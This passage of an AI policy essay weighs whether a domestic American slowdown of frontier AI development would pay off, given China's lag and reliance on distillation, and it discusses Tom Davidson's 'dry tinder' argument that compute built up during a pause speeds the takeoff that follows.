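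The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. The group puts China four to eight months behind but thinks it would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. On that estimate, a Chinese lab eight months behind would progress at about two-thirds of its usual speed during the halt. A three-month pause would then shrink the American leader's lead over China by about two months instead of three.

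A short pause might not even have that effect. Chinese labs could spend the first few months learning from models that American companies had already released, and slow down only when they had little left to copy. The reply also fails if the leader pauses alone, because if Anthropic stopped and OpenAI didn't, Chinese labs could keep copying OpenAI's newest models.

Better security could strengthen the case for a domestic slowdown. If American labs raced to build a superhuman model and China stole it a week later, their lead would shrink to a week, however long it had been. A lab that used a three-month pause to secure its models might end up further ahead of China than one that never paused.

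The AI Futures Project also argues that China might want to slow down for its own safety, and that American labs could speed up again if it didn't. The second point is reasonable while China is months behind, but it depends on noticing in time that China is catching up. Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trailed American models ranged from a few weeks to seven months. If a government restarted the race late, with much more capable AI than today's, it might do so when a mistake would do the most damage.

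Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would raise the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from 25% to 45%. If his estimates are even roughly right, the trade seems worthwhile for most people, though someone who thinks Chinese control of powerful AI would be nearly as bad as a takeover may still prefer to race.

### A faster race afterwards

A slowdown can also make a later race more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares unused computing power to tinder that builds up before a fire. If labs keep installing chips while they hold back their software, they will be able to progress much faster once the slowdown ends.

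He is criticizing Plan A, the international slowdown, in which the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040 it could take less than a day, and more countries and companies would have enough chips to start one. Labs would also have a store of published algorithms that the deal had stopped them from using.

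Plan A is meant to prevent this by letting America and China destroy each other's datacentres if either breaks the deal. Davidson doubts that the two countries would detect cheating quickly enough, or that a government would go through with destroying a large part of the world economy. An American law wouldn't need such a threat, because the government could send auditors into a lab or shut down its computers.

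A domestic slowdown would also be much shorter. Computing power grows about fivefold a year, so by the same rule a one-year pause would make the takeoff that followed about three times as fast, compared with 25 times after three years of Plan A. The AI Futures Project considers this problem less important for domestic rules.

It could still matter for a pause of a few months. After three months, labs would have about one and a half times as much computing power and could progress about a third faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year might then take nine or ten months, so superintelligence would arrive only about a month later than without the pause. Researchers would have three more months to study models just before takeoff, but two or three months less to study the more dangerous ones that followed.

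A law could limit this effect by keeping the minimum shares for customers and safety in place after the pause, so that most of the new chips didn't go to capability work. Davidson instead suggests stopping the construction of chips and datacentres first and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. That might work under an international deal. If America did it alone, China could keep adding chips, and American labs would lose the advantage in computing power that makes a domestic slowdown feasible.
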